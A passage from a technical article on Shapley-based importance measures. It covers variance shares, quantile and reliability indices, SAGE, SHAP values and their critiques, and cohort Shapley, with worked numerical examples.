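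The better scale depends on what matters about Y. The original scale is the natural choice if Y is a loss in euros that someone must pay, while the log scale is better for telling whether the loss is in the thousands or the millions. The original scale gives much more weight to large outputs. The largest 1% account for about 98% of the average squared output, so shares on that scale mostly describe rare extreme cases.

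### Quantiles and failures

The upper tail dominates the variance in that example, but variance can also obscure an input's effect on the tail. It measures squared distance from the mean in both directions, so it can't distinguish an input that causes unusually high outputs from one that causes unusually low ones. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps (2021), in *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis*, study indices for a chosen quantile instead. For the 90% quantile, the level that the output exceeds one time in ten, they replace squared error with a penalty of 0.9 per unit when the output is above the prediction and 0.1 per unit when it is below. The constant prediction with the smallest average penalty is then the 90% quantile, just as the mean has the smallest average squared error. An input is important if knowing it lowers the average penalty.

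One of their examples is Y = X₁ − X₂, where both inputs are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so they are never negative but occasionally very large. Each input accounts for half of the variance. By the quantile index, X₁ has more influence on quantiles above the median and X₂ on those below it. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps also propose Shapley effects for quantiles. With the reduction in average penalty as the value function, X₁ gets a 76% share at the 90% quantile, and X₂ gets the same share at the 10% quantile. Y can be very high only when X₁ is large, because subtracting X₂ never raises Y above X₁.

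Engineers often care whether an output crosses a threshold, such as when the water passes the dyke or a part breaks. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* warns that an analysis of the plain output may be uninformative about failure. Dividing the variance of a failure indicator, the 0-or-1 output described in section 4, instead measures each input's influence on whether failure occurs. A separate kind of analysis uses only the failing cases to identify what drives the output within them.

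In the toy flood simulator, the dyke's share of the variance of the damage is 25%. If failure means a damage of 6, the dyke's share of the variance of the failure indicator is half (section 4). If failure means any damage, the flow alone determines it and the dyke's share is zero. Because the shares depend on the threshold, the analyst has to choose it for practical reasons before looking at them.

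Estimating the shares also takes many model runs when failures are rare. For a failure probability of one in a million, plain random sampling needs about 100 million runs to estimate even the probability to within 10%. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) uses importance sampling, which draws more cases near failure and corrects for this with weights. The same runs can then be used to estimate both the probability and the shares.

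### Whether the axioms suit variance

The equal split of interactions follows from symmetry (section 2). It is easiest to accept for a pure interaction such as f = X₁X₂, where the inputs are independent with mean zero, because neither input explains any of the variance without the other.

The split looks odder when the inputs differ in size. Kumar and colleagues point out that in a product of this kind, the Shapley value credits all the inputs equally for a prediction, even if one is much larger than the others. Variance is divided the same way. If X₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and X₂ one of 100, each gets half of the variance of 10,000. In one sense this is right, because halving either standard deviation cuts the variance to a quarter. But reducing the standard deviation of X₁ by one unit removes all the variance, while reducing that of X₂ by one unit removes about 2%. Equal credit suits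 someone who thinks in proportional improvements, but the axioms contain no information about which improvements are feasible or what they cost.

Additivity is more controversial. Kumar and colleagues cite the textbook by the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", symmetry and the dummy axiom. They object that the sum of two games often has no useful meaning, so it is unclear why a fair division should satisfy additivity.

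To see what additivity contributes, Kumar and colleagues drop it and consider a rule that gives nothing to inputs that add nothing and divides the total equally among the rest. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom. For f = X₁ + 10X₂, with independent inputs of variance 1, it gives each input 50.5 of the 101 units of variance, whereas the Shapley value gives them 1 and 100. The Shapley shares are thus sensible for a sum because of additivity. Kumar and colleagues argue, however, that the Shapley value is as uninformative about products as the equal-amounts rule is about sums, at least for someone who wants to know which input change would alter the prediction most.

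Mase and colleagues also call the fourth axiom, additivity, "more debatable" than symmetry and the dummy axiom, but they use it. They find the axioms persuasive if the value function is reasonable, and attribute the important differences between Shapley methods to the choice of value function. Additivity also lets them combine an input's importance over a set of cases. This answers the objection better than an appeal to convenience. If each case has its own game, it is natural to average the games over the cases, and additivity ensures that the shares average in the same way. This doesn't show that additivity is necessary, but Young's theorem (section 1) gives the same formula without it.

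Statisticians have also objected to averaging over all groups of inputs. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that Shapley values can be useful for computer experiments, but that in regression it is unclear why models with only some of the variables should affect a variable's importance in the full model. Suppose an outcome is βZ₁ plus noise, and d explanatory variables with variance 1 are all perfect copies of Z₁. The Shapley value gives each variable β²/d, which shrinks toward zero as d grows. The paper's preferred measure, which tries to remove the effect of correlation, gives β², but with an infinitely wide confidence interval because the data cannot separate the copies.

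The objection is weaker for a simulator, because a group of inputs is then a possible state of knowledge about one fixed function, not a model that somebody would have to choose to fit. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, propose more statistical axioms and recommend a modified version of measuring how much accuracy is lost when one variable is left out. However, they call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases.

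### Variance of the output and accuracy

Studies of a simulator often treat its output as the quantity of interest. A machine-learning model, however, predicts a real outcome, and may predict it badly. Mase and colleagues separate three meanings of an input's importance: changing the input might change the real outcome, removing it might make the predictions less accurate, or changing it might change the prediction. Shapley effects concern only the third, so they can be large for an input that has no causal effect on the real outcome and makes the predictions worse.

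SAGE, short for Shapley Additive Global importancE, divides accuracy instead. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a group u as the amount by which knowing it reduces the model's average loss:

val(u) = E[loss(f₀, Y)] − E[loss(f_u(X_u), Y)],

where Y is now the real outcome, f₀ is the average prediction, and f_u(X_u) = E[f(X) | X_u] is the model's best-informed output when only the inputs in u are known. The loss can be squared error or, for classification, cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the class that turns out to be right.

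With squared error, the definition simplifies to

val(u) = 2 cov(Y, f_u(X_u)) − var(f_u(X_u)).

The second term is the explained variance from earlier sections with a minus sign, so variation in the predictions lowers the total unless it follows the outcome.

Suppose the outcome is X₁ plus independent noise of variance 1, but a model has wrongly learned f = X₁ + X₂, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The Shapley effects are 1 and 1. For SAGE, the value of X₁ alone is 2 − 1 = 1, that of X₂ alone is 0 − 1 = −1, and that of both together is 2 − 2 = 0, so the SAGE values are 1 and −1. They sum to zero because the model's mean squared error is 2, the same as if it always predicted the mean outcome. An analyst who saw only the Shapley effects would learn that the model relies equally on both inputs, but not that using X₂ increases its error.

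The two measures agree in some cases. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) rewrites explained variance as a constant minus the average squared distance between f_u(X_u) and the full model's output. Shapley effects are thus SAGE values with the model's own output in place of the real outcome. Covert and colleagues also show that the two agree for a real outcome if the loss is squared error and the model is the conditional expectation E[Y | X], the best possible prediction from the inputs. No trained model matches E[Y | X] exactly, but the gap should be small for a very accurate one.

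Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by retraining models on thousands of random subsets of inputs and correlating each model's performance with the sum of its inputs' scores. On bank-marketing data the correlation was 0.994, against 0.992 for a permutation test, which shuffles one input at a time and records the loss of accuracy. On breast-cancer data it was 0.861, slightly below the 0.872 from scoring each input by how well it predicts alone. SAGE was the best or nearly the best method on all five data sets, but its lead was often tiny. A more distinctive use of SAGE was finding faulty data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in the bank's test data, the month's SAGE value fell sharply.

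SAGE is defined using the conditional treatment, so an input the model doesn't use can get credit through correlation. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) counts this as a failure to measure what the model gains from an input. In practice, Covert and colleagues use the interventional treatment, which has the advantages and drawbacks described in section 3. A high score is also not always a reason to keep an input when building a smaller model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms alone do not guarantee a good selection.

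### Local, sensitivity and risk games

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) places these measures in one scheme. All of them start from a model's prediction when only some inputs are known, and they differ in what they compute from it.

| Game | Value of a group of inputs | Shapley values | Requires real outcomes |
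|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The prediction for one case | SHAP values | No |
| Sensitivity | The variance of the prediction over all cases | Shapley effects | No |
| Risk | Minus the average loss of the prediction | SAGE values | Yes |

Within each game, Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to measure an input's effect. The pure effect is what the input adds by itself, the full effect is what it adds when all the others are already included, and the partial effect is its Shapley value. In the sensitivity game with independent inputs, these are the first-order index, the total index and the Shapley effect, respectively. Permutation tests belong to the risk game and measure a full effect.

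Fumagalli and colleagues advise practitioners choosing a method to decide whether to explain one case or the model's general behaviour, whether to report on single inputs, groups or interactions, how much the inputs' distribution should affect the explanation, and how much of the interactions to include. Those explaining general behaviour must also choose between sensitivity and risk.

Their analysis of a California house-price model shows why the last of the four matters. In the sensitivity game, median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, because the model used it mainly in combination with latitude and longitude. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices might have dropped income from the model.

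## Comparing variance shares with the attribution of one prediction

A variance share describes a function's behaviour over a whole distribution of cases, but a loan applicant who gets a low score wants to know about one case. SHAP values, the Shapley values of the local game in Fumagalli and colleagues' scheme, use Shapley's formula to divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. They have an exact link to Shapley effects, but an input with a large variance share can still have a SHAP value of zero for a particular prediction.

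### The value function for one case

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the Shapley formula to single predictions several years before Owen applied it to variance. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) lists a 2009 version in which Štrumbelj and colleagues retrained the model without the unknown inputs, and a 2010 version that kept the model and drew the unknown inputs at random. Borgonovo and colleagues attribute the conditional version, which draws the unknown inputs given the known ones, to a 2014 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, with a software package.

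For a case x, the value of a group u of inputs is

val_x(u) = E[f(X) | X_u = x_u] − E[f(X)].

This is the best prediction of the output for someone who knows only this case's values for the inputs in u, minus the average prediction. It is zero when no inputs are known and f(x) − E[f(X)] when all are known, so the SHAP values sum to that difference. Owen's game uses the same best prediction but takes its variance over all cases. In Gevaert and Saeys' classification, Shapley effects and conditional SHAP values treat unknown inputs the same way and differ only in that Shapley effects divide the variance of the output, while SHAP values divide one prediction's difference from the average.

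A second difference, in practice, is how the unknown inputs are drawn. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, draws the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, as Kumar and colleagues point out. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026), this interventional version has since become the dominant one, and the most widely used software packages compute it. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent.

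SHAP values are easiest to interpret for a linear model with independent inputs. Kumar and colleagues show that each input's SHAP value is then its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. If a credit score rises by 3 points per year of employment, an applicant employed two years longer than average gets 6 points for employment.

### ANOVA terms at the case

For independent inputs, SHAP values have the same form as Shapley effects. The best prediction from a group u is the overall mean plus the ANOVA terms of every non-empty subset of u, evaluated at the case. Subtracting the mean gives

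val_x(u) = the sum, over all non-empty subsets v of u, of f_v(x_v).

Section 2 wrote explained variance as the same sum, with the variance σ²_v in place of the term f_v(x_v). *PDD-SHAP* (2022) notes that Owen's proof does not depend on any property of variance. Each term therefore splits equally among its inputs:

φ_j(x) = the sum, over all subsets u that contain j, of f_u(x_u) / |u|.

*Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) proves this term by term. As in section 2, each term averages to zero until all its inputs have entered, so the last input to enter adds the term's whole value.

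In the running example, f = X₁ + X₂ + 2X₂X₃, the ANOVA terms are X₁, X₂ and 2X₂X₃. The SHAP values are therefore

φ₁ = x₁, φ₂ = x₂ + x₂x₃, φ₃ = x₂x₃.

At x = (2, 1, −1), the prediction is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and the average prediction is 0. The SHAP values are 2, 0 and −1. X₂ accounts for half of the variance of f, but its SHAP value here is 0. The table lists what each input adds to the best prediction in each order.

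| Order of entry | X₁ adds | X₂ adds | X₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Learning that X₂ is 1 raises the prediction by 1 if X₃ is still unknown, but lowers it by 1 if X₃ is already known to be −1. These effects cancel, so X₂ has a SHAP value of zero even though it changes the prediction in every order. Setting X₂ to its mean of 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2.

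X₂'s value of zero is also the mean of the +1 it adds when it enters first and the −1 it adds when it enters last. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* proves this relationship more generally, for functions without interactions among three or more inputs. This corresponds to the result in section 2 that, for these functions, an input's Shapley effect is the mean of its first-order and total indices. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* finds that the SHAP package starts with the smallest and largest groups, and that about 2d groups, rather than 2^d, give exact values when a function has only main effects and pairwise interactions.

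When the inputs are dependent, the Shapley value still splits each Möbius weight of the game equally, but *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* notes that these weights are no longer ANOVA effects. Ferrere and colleagues instead divide the terms of the generalized ANOVA. For the function f = 2X₁ + X₂ from section 3, with a correlation of 0.5, those terms are 2X₁ and X₂, so the attributions at (1, 1) are 2 and 1. The conditional SHAP values are 1.75 and 1.25, because each input carries information about the other.

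### The covariance link

Over all cases, the covariance between an input's conditional SHAP value and the prediction equals the input's Shapley effect:

cov(φ_j(X), f(X)) = Shapley effect of j.

The proof takes three steps and does not require independent inputs.

1. Whatever the values of the inputs in u, the error of the best prediction, f(X) − E[f(X) | X_u], averages to zero. The error is therefore uncorrelated with the best prediction itself, and cov(E[f | X_u], f) = var(E[f | X_u]), the explained variance of u.
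2. A SHAP value is a weighted average of differences E[f | X_u and X_j] − E[f | X_u], over the groups u without j. By step 1, the covariance of each difference with f is the increase in explained variance when j joins u.
3. The Shapley formula gives these increases the same weights as the differences, so the weighted average of the increases is the Shapley effect.

The flood simulator from section 1 has only four equally likely cases, so the link between variance shares and SHAP values is easy to check. The SHAP values come from the ANOVA terms in section 1. The last two columns show each SHAP value multiplied by the difference between the damage and its average of 2.

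| Flow | Dyke | Damage minus average | SHAP, flow | SHAP, dyke | Product, flow | Product, dyke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 6 |
| high | high | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| low | low | −2 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 5 | −1 |
| low | high | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The averages of the products are the Shapley effects from section 2, 4.5 and 1.5.

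An input's share of the variance is the slope of the least-squares line fitted to a plot of its SHAP values against the predictions for many cases. This slope equals the covariance of the SHAP value and the prediction, divided by the variance of the prediction. In the running example, the slopes are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, so for a prediction one unit above average, the lines give estimated SHAP values of 0.17, 0.5 and 0.33. The case (2, 1, −1) has such a prediction, but its actual SHAP values are 2, 0 and −1. The shares describe how SHAP values tend to change with the prediction, and individual cases can be far from the line.

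Any attribution whose values sum to the prediction minus the average divides the variance in this way, because the values' covariances with the prediction sum to var(f). The result equals the Shapley effects only for conditional SHAP values. For f = 2X₁ + X₂ with a correlation of −0.8, the interventional SHAP values are 2x₁ and x₂, and their covariances with f are 2.4 and −0.6. X₂ has the same negative share in the interventional variance game in Section 3. Applying the covariance formula to the output of standard software therefore does not generally give Shapley effects when the inputs are correlated.

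Borgonovo and colleagues state a closely related fact, that the variance of the conditional value function over cases is Owen's value function. Other papers link the two kinds of attribution through a squared quantity for each case. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) treats the squared-distance form of explained variance from section 5 as an average of games, one for each case. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) uses the squared distance from the real outcome, and the resulting contributions average to SAGE values with the sign reversed, because a useful input lowers the error. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) divides each case's squared distance from the average prediction among the inputs, and these shares average to the Shapley effects (section 7).

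### Averaging the size of SHAP values

Analysts who want a global measure from SHAP values rarely use the covariance. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the two most common summaries are the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values. Neither is the Shapley effect, and in the running example all three measures rank the inputs differently. The mean absolute values depend on the shape of the input distributions, so the table gives them for standard normal inputs and for inputs that are +1 or −1 with equal probability.

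| Input | Shapley effect | Mean squared SHAP | Mean absolute SHAP, normal inputs | Mean absolute SHAP, ±1 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| X₂ | 3 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| X₃ | 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 2.37 | 3 |

X₃ ranks above X₁ by Shapley effect, ties with it by mean squared SHAP value, and ranks below it by mean absolute SHAP value when the inputs are normal. When the inputs are ±1, all three have the same mean absolute SHAP value.

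The mean squared SHAP value is too small because it averages over orders before squaring. X₃ adds 2x₂x₃ to the best prediction in half of the orders and nothing in the other half. The squares of these amounts average 4 and 0 over the cases, and the mean of 4 and 0 is the Shapley effect, 2. The SHAP value first averages the amounts to x₂x₃, whose square averages only 1. For independent inputs the mean squared SHAP value is

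the sum, over all subsets u that contain j, of σ²_u / |u|²,

so an input gets a quarter of each interaction with one other input instead of half. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the mean squared conditional SHAP value is at most the Shapley effect, even when the inputs are dependent. The two are equal if the inputs are independent and f has no interactions.

Taking absolute values leads to a different problem, because main effects and interactions can cancel before the absolute value is taken. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) points this out by writing the mean absolute SHAP value in its ANOVA form. In the case (2, 1, −1), for example, the terms x₂ = 1 and x₂x₃ = −1 cancel, so the case adds nothing to X₂'s average. The paper also offers an alternative, which takes the absolute value of each term before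 adding them. For normal inputs, this raises X₂'s score from 0.93 to 1.43 and leaves the other two unchanged. Like the mean absolute SHAP values, the new scores don't sum to the variance or to any other fixed total.

The usual summaries are also harder to estimate than they look. Whitehouse and colleagues observe that nobody had a method for computing confidence intervals for these summaries, despite their popularity. They construct such intervals for the SHAP values of the true relation between inputs and outcome, not those of a fitted model. The mean absolute value needs extra smoothing because the absolute value function has a corner at zero.

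### What the local value function lacks

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that dividing a prediction loses two properties that make Shapley effects interpretable. Explained variance is never negative, and it never falls when another input becomes known, so a larger value means a better prediction. The local value function has neither property, because it measures whether a group's prediction is high or low rather than how accurate it is. In the case (2, 1, −1), the local value is 0 with no inputs known, 2 with X₁, 3 with X₁ and X₂, and 1 with all three. Someone who knows only X₁ and X₂ predicts 3, which is further from the true output of 1 than the average prediction of 0.

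Without these properties, a zero is hard to interpret. With independent inputs, a Shapley effect of zero means that the input adds no explained variance in any order, so f does not depend on it. A SHAP value of zero can instead mean that positive and negative contributions cancel. SHAP values also cannot be read as percentages of a whole. In the same case, they would be 200%, 0% and −100%. If X₁ were 1 instead of 2, the prediction would equal the average, so the SHAP values of 1, 0 and −1 would sum to zero and the percentages would be undefined.

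SHAP values show direction, which variance shares do not. For example, the value of −1 for X₃ means that X₃ lowered this prediction. Amoukou and Brunel cite an argument by Feldman that a measure of importance should be positive because information is never negative. This is persuasive if SHAP values are supposed to measure importance, but less so if they are supposed to describe what pushed a prediction up or down, which requires negative numbers. If they are read the second way, though, ranking inputs by the size of their SHAP values is doubtful, because an input with large opposing contributions can rank last.

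### Equal credit in a product

Kumar and colleagues objected to equal credit in a product of independent inputs with mean zero (Section 5). The best prediction is zero until all d inputs are known, so the last input to enter adds all of f(x). Each input therefore gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value.

Let f = X₁X₂X₃, where each input has a standard deviation of 1. For the case (3, 0.5, 2), the prediction is 3, and each input gets a credit of 1. X₂ is only half a standard deviation from zero, and if it were 1, the prediction would be 6. Most people would say that X₂ kept this prediction low, yet it gets the same positive credit as the two inputs with large values.

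Variance shares also credit the inputs of such a product equally, but the objection to this is weaker for them in this example. The three inputs have the same role in f and the same distribution, so there is no reason to treat them differently over all cases. In a single case their values differ, and the SHAP values do not reflect that difference.

One reply is that equal credit depends on the inputs having mean zero. If f = X₁X₂ and both inputs have mean 1, the ANOVA terms are x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1 and (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1). At (3, 1.1), the prediction is 2.3 above its average of 1, and X₁ gets 2.1 of this while X₂ gets 0.2. Equal credit for the whole prediction is therefore an extreme outcome, although every joint term is still split equally. Another reply is to leave the joint term undivided. Fumagalli and colleagues' scheme includes measures of interaction as well as measures for single inputs. For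 the product of three zero-mean inputs, an interaction measure would accurately report the whole prediction as a joint effect, but it would not score each input separately.

### Inputs that make no difference at the case

When the flow in the flood simulator is low, the damage is zero at either dyke height, yet the dyke height has a SHAP value of 0.5 if the dyke is low and −0.5 if it is high. These values come from the ordering in which the dyke height is added before the flow. Someone who knows that the dyke is low but doesn't yet know the flow expects more damage than average.

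Amoukou and Brunel give a more general version of this example:

f = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ if X₆ is negative, and a₃X₃ + a₄X₄ if X₆ is positive,

where all the inputs are independent. X₆ acts as a switch between two linear formulas. For a case with negative X₆, the model uses only X₁ and X₂, but X₃ still gets

½ × P(X₆ > 0) × a₃ × (x₃ − E[X₃]).

The factor of one half appears because X₃ adds nothing in the orders where X₆ enters before it. Suppose all the coefficients are 1, all the means are zero, and X₆ is positive half of the time. If X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1, X₃ = 4, X₄ = 0 and X₆ is negative, the prediction is 2. X₃ gets the most credit, 1, even though this prediction does not use it. X₁ and X₂ get 0.75 each, X₄ gets 0, and X₆ gets −0.5.

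Amoukou and Brunel extend the result to every function that is linear within box-shaped regions, and argue that neural networks with piecewise-linear activations present similar difficulties. They also write that SHAP values can credit globally irrelevant inputs. However, they define only the inputs that mark the boundaries between regions as globally relevant, so an input they call irrelevant can still have a coefficient in some other region. With independent inputs, the dummy axiom ensures that an input f never uses gets a SHAP value of zero.

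*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses logic to define which inputs are relevant to a prediction. A set of inputs is an abductive explanation if fixing them all at the case's values guarantees the model's output, but fixing only some of them does not. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. One example is a classifier with three inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output equals the second input when the first is 1 and the third input when the first is 0. For the case (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The first two inputs form the only abductive explanation, so the third input is irrelevant.

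If all eight combinations are equally likely, the average output is ½, so the SHAP values must sum to −½. They are −¼ for the first input, −⅜ for the second and +⅛ for the third. The first input is a switch, as X₆ was, and the third input gets credit for the same reason. Learning first that the third input is 1 raises the probability of an output of 1 from ½ to ¾.

Huang and Marques-Silva also find classifiers for which a relevant input gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, and others for which an irrelevant input ranks above relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the argument with proofs for classifiers with more inputs. For classifiers whose Shapley values can be computed exactly, the ranking from the SHAP tool almost never matched the exact ranking, which is evidence against the tool's approximation rather than the definition of Shapley values.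 Huang and Marques-Silva's own measure scores each input by its role in the minimal sets and gives irrelevant inputs zero, but it requires listing all those sets, which is difficult for complex models.

These objections do not apply to variance shares. In the switch function, X₃ has 18.75% of the variance, which is reasonable because it affects the output in half of the cases. In the other half, when X₆ is negative, X₃ still gets a SHAP value, but that value is unrelated to the prediction. These cases therefore contribute nothing to the covariance, and X₃'s whole share comes from cases where f uses it. In the flood table, the dyke's products in the two low-flow rows are −1 and 1, which cancel in the same way. In the logical example, the third input has 37.5% of the variance, all of it from cases where the first input is 0. It would be a mistake to apply such a share to a case where the switch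 is set the other way.

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* reports one reply to SHAP's critics, from 2020, in which Chen and colleagues see nothing wrong with the general approach and leave users to work out which kind of Shapley value fits their problem. That is a good answer to the dispute between conditional and interventional values, but it doesn't help with the switch examples if those are the only two choices. The inputs in these examples are independent, so both kinds of value give the same credit.

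A better defence is that SHAP values describe how the best prediction changes, on average, as someone learns the inputs in a random order, whereas Huang and Marques-Silva ask which inputs logically guarantee the output once their values are fixed. As an average change in prediction, +⅛ for the third input is correct, since learning it early changes what one should expect. But a person who asks why the model gave this answer already knows all the inputs, and may not care what someone with less information would have predicted.

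The analyst can also choose the reference cases, as in a framework by Merrick and Taly that Kumar and colleagues describe. The SHAP values then explain why this prediction differs from those of the chosen cases. If the reference cases for the switch function all have negative X₆, only one formula is used, so X₁ and X₂ get 1 each and X₃ gets zero. If the reference cases for the classifier all have a first input of 1, the second input gets −½ and the third gets zero.

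However, the switch also gets zero in both examples, because its setting is the same in every case being compared. In the classifier, this means the first input gets no credit, although Huang and Marques-Silva count it as relevant. A narrow reference group is better for someone who takes the switch's setting as given, but worse for someone who wants to know whether the switch mattered. Amoukou and Brunel's regional method (section 7) finds suitable groups of cases from the data, but it can't determine which of these two purposes a person has.

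## Splitting the variance shares over individual cases

A Shapley effect is an average over cases, so each case's contribution to it can be measured. Masayoshi Mase, Art Owen and Benjamin Seiler proposed one way to do this in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*. Their method, cohort Shapley, compares a case with similar cases from the data, and a squared version of it splits every Shapley effect over the individual cases.

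### Cohorts of similar cases

The method needs a table of cases with a prediction for each. The analyst picks a target case and decides, for each input, which other cases count as similar to it. "Similar" can mean equal for an input with few possible values, or within a chosen distance for a continuous input. The cohort for a group u of inputs consists of all cases similar to the target on every input in u. If u is empty, the cohort is the whole table. The target belongs to every cohort, so no cohort is empty.

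The value of a set of inputs u is the average prediction in its cohort minus the average prediction in the whole table. An input's cohort Shapley value is therefore the average change in the cohort's average prediction when the analyst narrows the cohort on that input. If no other case matches the target on all the inputs, the Shapley values sum to the target's prediction minus the average prediction in the whole table.

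This is the conditional treatment from section 3, with the table as the joint distribution. The method never runs the model, so the model's output on impossible combinations cannot affect the values, and the model can be secret. But the method can credit an input that the model ignores. Mase and colleagues give an example with three inputs, each 0 or 1, and the function x₁ − 2x₂. If all eight combinations are equally common, the values for the case (0, 0, 0) are −0.5, 1 and 0. If the combination (1, 1, 0) cannot occur and the other seven are equally common, the values are −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. The third input gets some credit because narrowing the table to cases where it is 0 raises the function's average from −0.43 to −0.33.

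Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) used this property in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend without using race as an input. They coded a prediction of reoffending as 1 and a prediction of not reoffending as 0. Among 5,278 defendants, race had a positive value for every Black defendant, averaging 0.067, and a negative value for every white defendant, averaging −0.101. The predictions therefore carry information about race, although a large value does not prove deliberate discrimination.

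The drawback is that the analyst has to define similarity. A strict definition leaves few cases in each cohort, which makes the averages noisy, while a loose one treats unlike cases as the same. Mase and colleagues cite work on related problems in which sorting a continuous variable into more than five or ten groups brought little benefit.

### The squared version

Averaged over all the cases, an input's cohort Shapley values come to zero. In the COMPAS data, for example, the positive values for Black defendants and the negative ones for white defendants cancel. Mase, Owen and Seiler therefore also define a squared value function. For a target case t,

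val_t(u) = (average prediction in t's cohort for u − overall average)².

The resulting squared cohort Shapley values average to the Shapley effects. The proof takes three steps.

1. The cohort's average is the best prediction for someone who knows only t's values for the inputs in u. The mean of val_t(u) over all cases t is therefore the variance of these predictions, which is the explained variance of u.
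2. The explained-variance game is thus the average of the games for the single cases.
3. By additivity, the Shapley values average in the same way (section 5).

The proof does not require independent inputs, but it needs a definition of similarity that sorts the cases into fixed bins. If "similar" means "within a certain distance", a case can be similar to two others that are not similar to each other, and the first step of the proof then holds only approximately.

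In the flood simulator from section 1, the average damage is 2. For a high flow and a low dyke, the best prediction is 4 from the flow alone, 3 from the dyke alone and 6 from both, so the squared distances from the average are 4, 1 and 16. The flow adds 4 if it enters first and 15 if it enters second, so its share is the average of the two, 9.5. The table lists the results for all four cases.

| Flow | Dyke | Squared distance from average | Share of flow | Share of dyke |
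|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | 16 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| high | high | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| low | low | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| low | high | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The averages are the Shapley effects from section 2. More than half of the flow's effect comes from the single case with a high flow and a low dyke. In the second row the damage equals the average, so the squared distance to divide is zero, but the individual shares are not. On average over the two orders, the high flow moves the prediction away from the average and the high dyke brings it back.

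In the running example, f = X₁ + X₂ + 2X₂X₃, the output for the case (2, 1, −1) from section 6 has a squared distance of 1 from the average output. The table shows how much each input adds to this squared distance.

| Order of entry | X₁ adds | X₂ adds | X₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 4 | 5 | −8 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 8 | 1 | −8 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 4 | −3 | 0 |
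| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 10/3 | 1/3 | −8/3 |

The −8 arises because learning X₃ lowers the prediction from 3 to 1 for someone who already knows X₁ and X₂, so the prediction's squared distance from the average falls from 9 to 1. Local shares can be negative even though their averages, the Shapley effects, never are (section 2).

### Other splits with the same averages

Section 6 showed that the covariance between an input's SHAP value and the prediction is the input's Shapley effect. This suggests a different local split, which multiplies each SHAP value by the prediction minus the average prediction. At (2, 1, −1) that difference is 1, so the shares equal the SHAP values, 2, 0 and −1. These shares also sum to the squared difference, which is 1, and average to the Shapley effects over all cases.

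The per-case game in *Improving KernelSHAP* gives a third split. The game scores a group of inputs by the negative squared error of the best prediction of the model's output from those inputs. An input gets a positive share if learning its value tends to bring the prediction closer to that output.

| What the input changes | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the average | 10/3 | 1/3 | −8/3 |
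| The prediction, times its final distance from the average | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Squared error, with a minus sign | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

Each row sums to 1, and the values from each of the three methods average to Shapley effects of 1, 3 and 2. The axioms do not determine which method to use, because every row consists of the Shapley values of some game for this case. Additivity determines only the average of the games.

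There are in fact infinitely many such splits. If m is a group's best prediction, μ the average and f the output, then

2(m − μ)(f − μ) = (m − μ)² − (m − f)² + (f − μ)².

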